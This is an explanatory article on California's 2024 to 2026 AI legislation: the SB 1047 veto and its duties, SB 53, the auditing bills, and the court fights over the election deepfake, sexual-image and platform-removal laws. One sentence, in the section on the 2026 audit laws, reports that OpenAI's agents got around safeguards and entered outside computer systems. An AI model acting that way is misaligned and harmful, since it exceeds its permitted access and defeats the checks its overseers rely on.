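# The AI laws Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047

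## What Newsom signed and what he vetoed in September 2024

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed 18 bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Most of the signed laws deal with deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered by computer to look or sound authentic), the data companies use to train AI, or the labelling of AI-made content. A few cover smaller matters such as schools and health insurance. SB 1047 would have put safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which legislators usually define by the amount of computing used to train them.

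Newsom's choice also mattered outside California, because Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI and 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, according to his veto message (Newsom, 2024). The state's legislators finish their session at the end of August, and the governor then has until the end of September to sign or veto the bills they passed. In 2024 they sent Newsom 38 AI bills, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

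### The 18 laws

On 17 September Newsom signed three laws on election deepfakes (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content*, 2024). The same day he signed two on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a real person's voice or likeness (Associated Press, *Newsom Signs Laws Cracking Down on Political, Hollywood ‘Deepfakes’*, carried by KMJ). On 19 September he signed two laws on sexual deepfakes and one on labelling AI-made content (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes*, 2024). He vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September, a day before the deadline, and signed SB 896 the same day. The governor's office gave no separate dates for the other nine laws, though it marked six of them as signed before the 29th.

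On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office put the number of signed bills at 17 in its release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), but listed 18 without explaining the difference. Assembly Bill (AB) 1831 and Senate Bill (SB) 1381 have identical descriptions, so someone may have counted them as one. The list below groups the bills by purpose (generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or video).

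| Purpose | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require a notice on AI-altered political advertisements, make large platforms remove or label deceptive election content, and ban people from knowingly spreading it near an election |
| Sexual imagery | AB 1831, SB 1381, SB 926, SB 981 | Extend child pornography law to AI-made material, criminalise realistic sexual fakes of real people, and make social media platforms take reports of them |
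| Performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Restrict digital replicas of dead personalities, and void some contract terms that permit replicas of living people |
| Training data | AB 2013 | Makes developers post information about the data they trained on |
| Identifying AI-made content | SB 942 | Makes developers mark what their systems produce and offer tools to detect it |
| Privacy | AB 1008 | Clarifies that personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act can take many forms, including information stored by AI systems |
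| Definition | AB 2885 | Gives California law one uniform definition of AI |
| Health care | AB 3030 | Makes certain health care providers tell patients when generative AI produced a message about their clinical information |
| Health care | SB 1120 | Makes insurers that use AI to review treatment requests base it on the patient's own history and circumstances, and bars it from supplanting the provider's decision |
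| Schools | AB 2876 | Makes the state's curriculum commission consider AI literacy for mathematics, science and history-social science |
| Schools | SB 1288 | Makes the state schools superintendent convene a working group on AI in education |
| State government and infrastructure | SB 896 | Makes state bodies disclose generative AI in their communications, and makes the emergency services office analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure |

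### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

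A state agency would have reset the computing thresholds by 2027 and every year after that. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a cheap model trained from scratch, however capable it was.

The bill's duties all concerned "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

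Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to do three main things:

- secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- build the ability to shut it down promptly and completely, which covered the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded;
- write a safety and security protocol, with a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, then publish it with redactions and let the state's Attorney General see the whole.

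Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. They could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

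Only the Attorney General could have sued over breaches of these safety duties. Violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have carried the largest penalties, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. Neither a catastrophe nor having a protocol on file would have automatically decided whether a developer was liable.

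### The veto message and the replies to it

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and may have to act alone if Congress does not. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. He added that any framework should be based on empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

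In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which his office released the same day, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible. If training cost is a poor measure of danger, a law based on it will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless uses. But the criticisms call for different changes to the bill. Concern about small models is a reason to extend SB 1047's duties to more developers, while concern about basic functions is a reason to lift them from some.

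The experts whom Newsom enlisted on the day of the veto offer a practical reason to measure size as well. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas test results exist only after development and a model's effect on the world shows only after release. A duty that applies before training, as SB 1047's shutdown and protocol duties did, needs a trigger that a developer can know by then, so it can't depend on where people will eventually use the model.

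Newsom's other point, his worry about small models, has held up fairly well. The same experts found that training compute is a limited predictor of risk, that more efficient methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance, and that companies increasingly use compute to run models as well as to train them. Their example of a small developer with a hugely influential model was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out after the veto.

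His argument about deployment is weaker, at least for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Somebody who wants help with a weapon can use a general-purpose chatbot, if it is capable enough, and does not need a model that a hospital or a power company has installed. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote that the choice was between making such systems safe during development and developing them unsafely, then restricting what users may do with them with no way to enforce the restrictions. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause these harms, and that the issue was whether large models would make it easier.

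Wiener's other main argument was that the veto left the big AI companies with no binding limits from any American lawmaker. They had promised to monitor and reduce the risks of their models, but those promises were voluntary and nobody could enforce them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, had backed the bill because he wanted "legislation with real teeth". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats might arrive quickly.

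The sponsors of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, named more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and Elon Musk among those who had supported or praised it in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The AI company Anthropic had judged the bill good on balance. Business groups were relieved by the veto. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, said in a CalChamber statement that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global hub of innovation.

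### The signed laws against the veto's own standard

Newsom presented the September 2024 package as the better way to regulate, with over a dozen laws that each addressed a specific, known risk. That description is mostly fair. SB 1120 governs a critical decision (whether an insurer approves treatment), AB 3030 covers a sensitive setting, and AB 1008 covers sensitive data, so these three match the veto message's criteria almost item by item. The laws on elections, sexual images and performers apply based on what the content shows and how someone uses it, regardless of the size of the model that produced it.

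AB 2013, the law on training data, is harder to reconcile with the veto message. As the legislature later summarised it, the law applies to any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 that a developer makes publicly available to Californians. It therefore covers even the most basic functions, such as writing birthday rhymes, as well as drafting medical notes. Because it has no cost threshold, it also covers far more developers than SB 1047 would have. Newsom could reasonably reply that posting a description of training data is a light duty, while SB 1047's duties were heavy, but he would then be objecting to the size of the burden rather than to a law that ignores where people use AI.

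Newsom was willing to let a simple measure of size decide who must comply with a law. AB 2655, the election law for online platforms, applies only to those with at least one million users in California. That threshold is not equivalent to the training-cost threshold in SB 1047, because a user count measures how many people a platform can affect and training cost does not.

The larger gap concerns catastrophic risk, the subject of the vetoed bill. Of the 18 laws, only SB 896 touches on it. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. According to the California Governor's Office, the emergency office was already working with frontier model companies on risks to energy infrastructure, and Newsom told it to take up water the following year and communications soon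 after. This work is useful, but none of the 18 laws requires developers to test a model, write a protocol or hold back a release. Newsom himself had written in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted". The opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, in Transformer, harshly criticises his motives, but it was right that the veto left some of the most concerning risks unaddressed, as far as binding duties on developers were concerned.

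Regulating outputs also carried a legal risk. Generative AI produces text, pictures and sound, and a state that restricts these is often restricting speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. When a law singles out speech for its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Challengers often begin by asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the judge decides the case. To get one, they generally have to show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair.

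### SB 53 and the return of outside audits

Newsom's expert group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published its report in June 2025. The group endorsed no particular bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment, and it advised against using training compute alone as a threshold for regulation.

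On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, but drops the $100 million cost test and reserves most duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. It leaves dangerous models from smaller companies to future legislation, a gap Newsom had complained of in SB 1047. The burden on developers is lighter than under SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047. Amendments had removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from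 $10 million to $1 million.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had got around safeguards and entered outside computer systems, and MLex (2026) observed that policymakers increasingly did not want AI companies to assess their own safety. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but the new framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

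## The election deepfake laws and the court rulings against them

The three election laws were the first in the package to reach court, because of a video about Kamala Harris. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad with the word "PARODY" in its title. In it, an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views, according to *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2024). Two days later Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an "ad" like this one should be illegal.

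Newsom signed the laws on 17 September and announced that he had done so. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The suit challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655 but not AB 2355. John Mendez, the federal judge in the case, later described AB 2839 as a response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. But an Assembly committee was already analysing AB 2655 in April, so the video can't have prompted the whole effort.

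### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) bars people who distribute election material from knowingly spreading "materially deceptive content", which means audio or visual media that someone has deliberately created or altered by computer so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. Minor edits, such as a change of brightness, do not count. The ban applies only if the distributor acts with malice, defined as knowing that the content is false or recklessly disregarding the truth.

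The ban covers fakes of candidates, elected officials, elections officials and voting equipment. A fake of a candidate breaks the law only if it is reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A fake of an elections official or voting equipment breaks it only if it is reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. A fake of an elected official breaks it if it is reasonably likely to do either.

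AB 2839 exempts online platforms from liability, but AB 2655, the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), regulates the large ones. They must give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content and respond to each report within 36 hours. If the content meets the law's tests and the platform knows this or recklessly ignores it, the platform must remove or label the content within 72 hours of the report. Platforms must also take down copies of anything they have already removed. The table compares the two laws as Newsom signed them.

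| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who distributes election material, with exceptions for platforms and some news media | Platforms with at least one million users in California |
| Period | 120 days before an election, and 60 days after it for fakes of elections officials and voting equipment | Removal from 120 days before an election and labelling from six months before, both until election day or, for some content, 60 days after |
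| Who may sue | Anyone who saw or heard the content, candidates and committees in the election, and elections officials | Candidates, elected officials and elections officials who reported the content, and state and local government lawyers |
| What they can win | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Court orders to remove or label content, or to fix the reporting system |
| Parody | Exempt if it carries a prescribed label | Exempt |

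AB 2355 is much milder. It requires notices on AI-altered advertisements only from political committees, not from someone like Kohls who posts jokes on a personal account. It does not ban any content.

### The Kohls video under AB 2839

AB 2839 took effect on the day Newsom signed it, 49 days before the presidential election. Kohls first posted his video before then, but the law would have applied if he had reposted it that autumn. Harris was a candidate, and Kohls knew she had never said the words in the video, so he would have met the law's definition of malice.

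It is harder to say whether a reasonable person would have taken the video for an authentic record. The title labeled it a parody, and few viewers would expect a candidate to call herself a diversity hire in her own advertisement. But the voice was realistic, and people often watch only a few seconds of a video. California's lawyers told the judge in 2024 that a voter could have concluded that the video was real, but in 2025 they would not say whether AB 2839 covered it.

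If the video counted as deceptive, it would probably have met the harm test as well. A recording in which a candidate belittles her own qualifications is reasonably likely to hurt her reputation, and the test did not require proof that it cost her any votes.

Kohls could then have relied only on the parody exemption, and the word "parody" in his title would not have been enough. His video would have had to display the sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video. At that size, the label would have covered the whole frame. Without it, anyone who had seen the video could have sued him for damages, but would have had to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

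### The rulings against AB 2839

Mendez granted a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024. California had argued that AB 2839 punished only knowing falsehoods that caused tangible harm, which the First Amendment does not always protect. Mendez answered that the law required only a likelihood of harm, and that courts had not recognised damage to someone's "electoral prospects" as a harm. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought people could answer a fake with more speech and its victims could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

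Mendez's reasoning is weak where he relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court decision, to argue that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. That decision protects criticism of government, but it also lets public officials win defamation suits over knowing or reckless falsehoods about themselves, and AB 2839 defines malice in nearly the same way. Mendez's objection that the law required no injury was stronger.

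The injunction stopped Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber from enforcing almost all of AB 2839 against anyone, not just Kohls. Mendez left in force only the labeling rule for audio recordings, which he found reasonable on its face. Bonta did not appeal. However, AB 2839 relied largely on private lawsuits, and the order bound only the two officials and people acting with them, so it did not formally prevent a candidate or an offended viewer from suing.

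The final judgment came on 29 August 2025, in the U.S. District Court, E.D. California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). By then the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another humorist, had joined the case. Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated in three ways:

- by content, because it singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting;
- by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate and left flattering ones alone;
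- by speaker, because candidates who faked themselves and broadcasters had easier rules than everyone else.

Defamation law also punishes only harmful falsehoods, but courts allow it as an old and narrow exception to the First Amendment, in which the person whose reputation suffered brings the case. AB 2839 let almost anyone sue, including people whom the fake had not harmed, and Mendez considered this the law's most significant departure from the recognised exceptions.

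California argued more convincingly that deepfakes were dangerous than that the law was well designed. It cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Its expert said that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for the government to counteract. The state also argued that the law did not cover obvious parody, because nobody would take it for an authentic record. It compared the law's labelling requirement to the disclosure rules for political donors and campaigns, which courts judge more leniently.

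The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, filed a brief supporting California that compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating government officials and using a person's likeness without permission. The comparison helps the state because those laws deal with deception about who is speaking and leave people free to express the same opinions in their own voice. But the group conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", and Mendez cited that concession when he ruled against the state.

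Mendez agreed with California that deepfakes put election integrity at risk, and again found a compelling interest. But the law failed strict scrutiny because he found no substantial evidence that less restrictive methods would be inadequate. He suggested that legislators could ban false statements about when and where to vote, ban speech that actually intimidates voters, or let only candidates who had suffered harm sue. The challengers' expert had also pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and to the chatbot Grok. The existence of these tools doesn't show that voters who saw a fake will see a correction before they vote, but the state had to prove that such alternatives wouldn't work.

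Mendez also held that the law was too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so its maker could not know in advance whether it would "harm" the candidate. The state's own lawyers could not classify the Kohls video, which made this objection hard to answer. Mendez also wrote that the parody label "would kill the joke". California proposed dropping the rule on font size to save the label, but he replied that the law would then require labels on humour while more harmful, deceptive fakes went without them.

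The 2025 order permanently bars Bonta and Weber from enforcing AB 2839, but only against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, so it protects far fewer people than the injunction did. It does not affect similar laws in other states. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, filed a separate suit against Minnesota's law on 27 September 2024.

### Section 230 and the law for platforms

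Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble had challenged the law, arguing that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

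Section 230 forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of somebody else's content, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Both sides agreed that X and Rumble were the kind of service it protects and that the content came from users. They disagreed only about whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), Judge Mendez reasoned that it did, because publishers decide whether to take content down and adding a label is similar to editing. He found that Section 230 also overrode the reporting requirement, which existed to serve the removal and labeling duties. The reporting requirement also conflicted, he found, with a separate part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they give users tools to restrict objectionable material.

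The legislators had been warned. The state Senate's own Judiciary Committee had predicted that the bill would probably face a challenge under Section 230.

The judgment of 20 August 2025 permanently bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. California then agreed with Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert not to enforce it against any online service that Section 230 protects, and Mendez approved the agreement on 28 August. Because the law targets those services, the agreement suspends nearly all of it in practice.

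California appealed on 19 September 2025, and filed its opening brief in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit the following January. The state makes three arguments, which X quotes in order to rebut them:

- *Platforms have no choice to make.* California says that the law does not treat platforms as publishers, because they must remove or label a covered deepfake whatever they think of it. X replies that Congress wanted platforms to make these decisions themselves, so a law that takes the decision away is exactly what Section 230 forbids.
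- *Platforms do not have to monitor.* According to California, they need only respond to reports. X answers that Section 230 protects decisions about removal whether or not a law requires monitoring, and that the duty to find copies of removed content is a form of monitoring anyway.
- *The duty comes from the statute.* California contends that a platform would be liable for disobeying AB 2655 and not for publishing. X points out that one could say this of any statute, and that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to claims under other statutes, including federal child pornography laws.

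X has the better case. The Ninth Circuit has repeatedly called removing users' posts a publishing activity, and a platform can comply with AB 2655 only by removing or labelling them. California comes close to conceding the point in its first argument, where it describes a state making the publisher's decision for the publisher.

X complains that it would have to judge reported posts within days, though it handles roughly 170 billion posts a year. It cites a real clip in which JD Vance says that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. Whoever posted the clip cut it just before he excluded himself and Donald Trump. The words are genuine but the clip arguably misrepresents what he meant, so it isn't clear whether it is "materially deceptive". X also notes that people could sue a platform for leaving a post up but not for wrongly taking it down, which would encourage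 platforms to remove too much.

X's brief is less convincing in its count of the people platforms would have to track. Mendez accepted that at least 866 people would qualify as candidates in the 2026 elections, but the brief's breakdown includes 539 county and city clerks, whom AB 2655 classes as elections officials. The legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF, 2026) argues on behalf of Rumble and the Babylon Bee that the law is a counterproductive answer to "a speculative problem". That description is hard to reconcile with Mendez's finding in the AB 2839 judgment that deepfakes do endanger elections.

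The challengers filed their answers on 11 March 2026, and Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, counted eleven outside briefs supporting them. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Even if California wins the appeal, which concerns only AB 2655, that law may not survive, because the challengers also say it violates the First Amendment and no court has yet decided that question. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline lists no appeal against the AB 2839 judgment, so that judgment seems to stand.

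### The 2026 rewrite of AB 2839

California's legislators responded to the AB 2839 judgment by amending the law through AB 502, a bill they already had before them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) described an early version as narrowing the law's scope. That version kept the 120-day period and the test of likely harm. The Senate shelved the bill ten days after the judgment and took it up again in June 2026 with larger changes, as LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026) records. The bill passed the Senate 30 to 9 and the Assembly 61 to 17. Newsom signed it on 19 September 2026, and it took effect immediately.

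The new text, which CalMatters (2026) carries, answers several of Mendez's objections:

| Objection | AB 2839 as signed in 2024 | After AB 502 |
|---|---|---|
| It punished only fakes that hurt a candidate | Content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the outcome | Content that would be material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in an election |
| Almost anyone could sue | Anyone who saw or heard the content, among others | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the election, and elections officials |
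| The parody label spoiled the joke | Label required for the exemption | No label needed if a reasonable person would understand that the content was parody |
| The label could fill the screen | At least as large as the largest other text | For video, at least 4% of the picture's height or width, whichever is less |

The ban on fakes of candidates and elected officials now starts 30 days before an election instead of 120. The ban on fakes of elections officials and voting equipment runs from 30 days before an election to 38 days after, so for the general election of 3 November 2026 it lasts until 11 December.

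Kohls would be much safer under the new rules. He posted his video 102 days before the election, outside the 30-day period. Had he posted it in October, he could still have argued that a reasonable person would recognize it as a joke. The new materiality test also removes the clearest sign of viewpoint discrimination, since a flattering fake can sway voters as much as a damaging one.

The law as AB 502 rewrote it still restricts political speech because of its content, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny again. Speakers still have to guess what would matter to a voter, which is only a little easier than guessing what would harm a candidate. Candidates can sue over a fake of somebody else, and no one has to prove actual harm. The 2025 order forbids enforcement of "AB 2839" against three plaintiffs, but it is uncertain whether that covers the rewritten section.

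On the same day, Newsom signed AB 686, which keeps an older and narrower deepfake law in force until 2031, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026). The older law covers fakes of candidates and requires an intent to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive voters. As it stood in 2024, it gave the candidate shown in the fake the right to sue, which is close to one of the limits Mendez later suggested.

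AB 2355 was still in force when Newsom signed these bills. AB 502 relies on it by letting candidates who publish fakes of themselves use AB 2355's notice instead of AB 2839's label. If anyone challenges AB 2355, California could again compare the required notice to campaign finance disclosure. Mendez rejected that comparison for comedians, partly because a forced label intrudes on creative work, but the comparison fits a political committee's advertisement much better.

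## The laws on AI-made sexual images and performers' digital replicas

Six laws in the September 2024 package cover non-political fakes of people's bodies, faces and voices. AB 1831, SB 1381, SB 926 and SB 981 deal with sexual images, while AB 2602 and AB 1836 deal with performers' digital replicas. All six took effect on 1 January 2025. Five of them look easier to defend in court than AB 2839, the election law that Judge Mendez struck down, because they target material the First Amendment does not protect, give rights to a particular victim, or regulate contracts. SB 981 is more open to legal challenge because it requires platforms to remove users' posts, as AB 2655 did.

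### Sexual images of children

Before 2025, a California prosecutor who charged someone with possessing child sexual abuse material had to prove that it depicted a real child. Police had already found people with AI-made images, but prosecutors could not charge them, according to the bill author's statement in the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1831* (2024). However, state law already made it a misdemeanour to distribute obscene material of any kind, and federal law banned obscene images of child abuse even if no real child appeared in them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1831* (2024) was therefore a little too broad in calling the use of generative AI to produce such images "not currently illegal in California".

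AB 1831 and SB 1381 amended different sections of the Penal Code, and neither could operate without the other. Following the Supreme Court, they treat images of real children more strictly than images of invented ones. States may ban sexual images of real children whether or not they are obscene, because making them harms the child. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban that covered images made without real children and did not require them to be obscene. To be obscene, a work taken as a whole must appeal to prurient interest, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

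The table lists the main offences from *California AB 1831 (Child Pornography Crimes)* (2024) and *California SB 1381* (2024), two entries in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Offence | Must the image be obscene? | Punishment for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing it for money | Yes | Two, three or six years in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both |
| Distributing it to an adult | Only if it shows no real child | Up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both; or state prison |
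| Distributing it to a minor | Only if it shows no real child | A felony sentence |
| Possessing it | Only if it shows no real child | State prison or up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both |
| Developing, copying or exchanging it (SB 1381) | No | Up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both |

The last offence applies to AI-made matter that "depicts a person under 18". It probably covers only real children, because it lacks the words "what appears to be" that AB 1831 uses for invented ones. It may also be the best fit for an altered photograph of a real child, because the possession offence still refers to a minor "personally" engaging in sexual conduct, which a child whose face was pasted into a picture has not done.

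Sentences for possession can rise to five years if a collection has more than 600 images and at least ten show a child under 12. Each video counts as 50 images. Legislators designed the threshold for collectors, but someone with an image generator could exceed it in an afternoon.

Assemblymember Marc Berman wrote AB 1831, and its sponsors included SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers, along with prosecutors and children's groups. Supporters argued that child actors were particularly vulnerable. One supporter, who had worked with Kaylin Hayman, a victim of altered sexual images, credited Hayman with a pivotal role in the bill's passage (Office of Assemblymember Berman, 2024). Microsoft and Snap also supported the bill, which the Assembly passed 71 to 0.

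ACLU California Action, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill unless it was amended, objecting that it would ban AI images that were not obscene and involved no real child, as well as pictures of adults who looked under 18. Berman replied that the bill banned images of invented children only if they were obscene, which is true of the final text. To address the objection about adults, the Assembly committee proposed limiting the "appears to be" wording to computer-made depictions. But the final possession offence covers obscene matter that "depicts what appears to be" a minor and does not clearly require that a computer made it, so an obscene film with a young-looking adult could fall within it.

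The ban on possession is also the part of AB 1831 most open to a constitutional challenge. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish people merely for keeping obscene material at home. The Court later allowed states to punish private possession of child pornography, but its reasons concerned the abuse of real children. A defendant who possessed only images that depict no real child could argue that *Stanley* protects him.

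California's legislators answered in the law itself that AI models had learned from datasets containing thousands of images of known victims, so generating new images harms those victims again. A Stanford Internet Observatory study supports the claim about the datasets. It found 3,226 suspected instances of child pornography in common training datasets, and others later confirmed many of them. But as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained, a model can also combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children with what it learned from lawful pornography. The legislators' argument therefore doesn't apply to every AI-made image.

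### Fake sexual images of real people

California already punished people who distributed someone's intimate images, but only if those involved had agreed or understood that the images would stay private. This left out fakes, since nobody has such an understanding about them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 926* (2024) gave the example of teenage boys who used cheap phone apps to digitally undress their female classmates.

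SB 926 makes it a crime to intentionally create and distribute a sexual image of an identifiable person that a reasonable person would believe is authentic, if the distributor knew or should have known that it would cause serious emotional distress and the victim suffered that distress (LegiScan, *CA SB926*, 2024). The statute does not require an intent to cause distress, although the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, which sponsored the bill, said it did.

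A first offence is a misdemeanour. A repeat offence, or one against a minor, carries up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both. The law exempts distributing an image to report a crime, in court proceedings, or in connection with a matter of public concern. A victim's fame alone does not make an image a matter of public concern.

The requirement of actual distress should help SB 926 in court, because Mendez faulted AB 2839 for punishing speech that was only likely to cause harm. But it also gives prosecutors more to prove. The law covers someone who "creates and distributes" a fake, so a person who only forwards one probably commits no crime. It also exempts anyone under 18, including the schoolboys in the committee's example.

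Those boys could in principle face more serious charges under AB 1831 and SB 1381, because the laws have no minimum age for offenders and a sexual fake of a classmate is an image of a real child. The Senate Committee on Public Safety had pointed out that child pornography convictions already ranged from possessing images of the rape of young children to a minor possessing a nude picture of a 17-year-old.

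### Removal from social media

California required social media platforms to take reports of child sexual abuse material, but had no matching rule for sexual fakes of adults. SB 981 supplies one. Under the text in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB981* (2024), a platform must let a Californian with an account report a realistic sexual fake of themselves. It then has to:

- hide the image temporarily while it considers the report;
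- confirm receipt within 48 hours and send an update within seven days after that;
- decide within 30 days of the confirmation whether the report has a reasonable basis, or within 60 days of the report if something beyond its control causes a delay;
- remove the image immediately if it does.

The temporary block is the part of SB 981 that matters most to a victim, who would otherwise wait a month while people copied the picture. It is also the easiest to abuse, because someone could report a lawful image and have it hidden before the platform checked whether they were the person in it. People without accounts cannot use the reporting system, and the law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and services that nonprofits run. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on general laws such as those on unfair business practices.

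According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Snap and the industry group TechNet supported SB 981, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it violated the First Amendment and Section 230. The Section 230 objection is strong, because Mendez struck down AB 2655 over a similar duty to act on users' posts. If the Ninth Circuit affirms that ruling, a platform could cite it to make nearly the same argument against SB 981.

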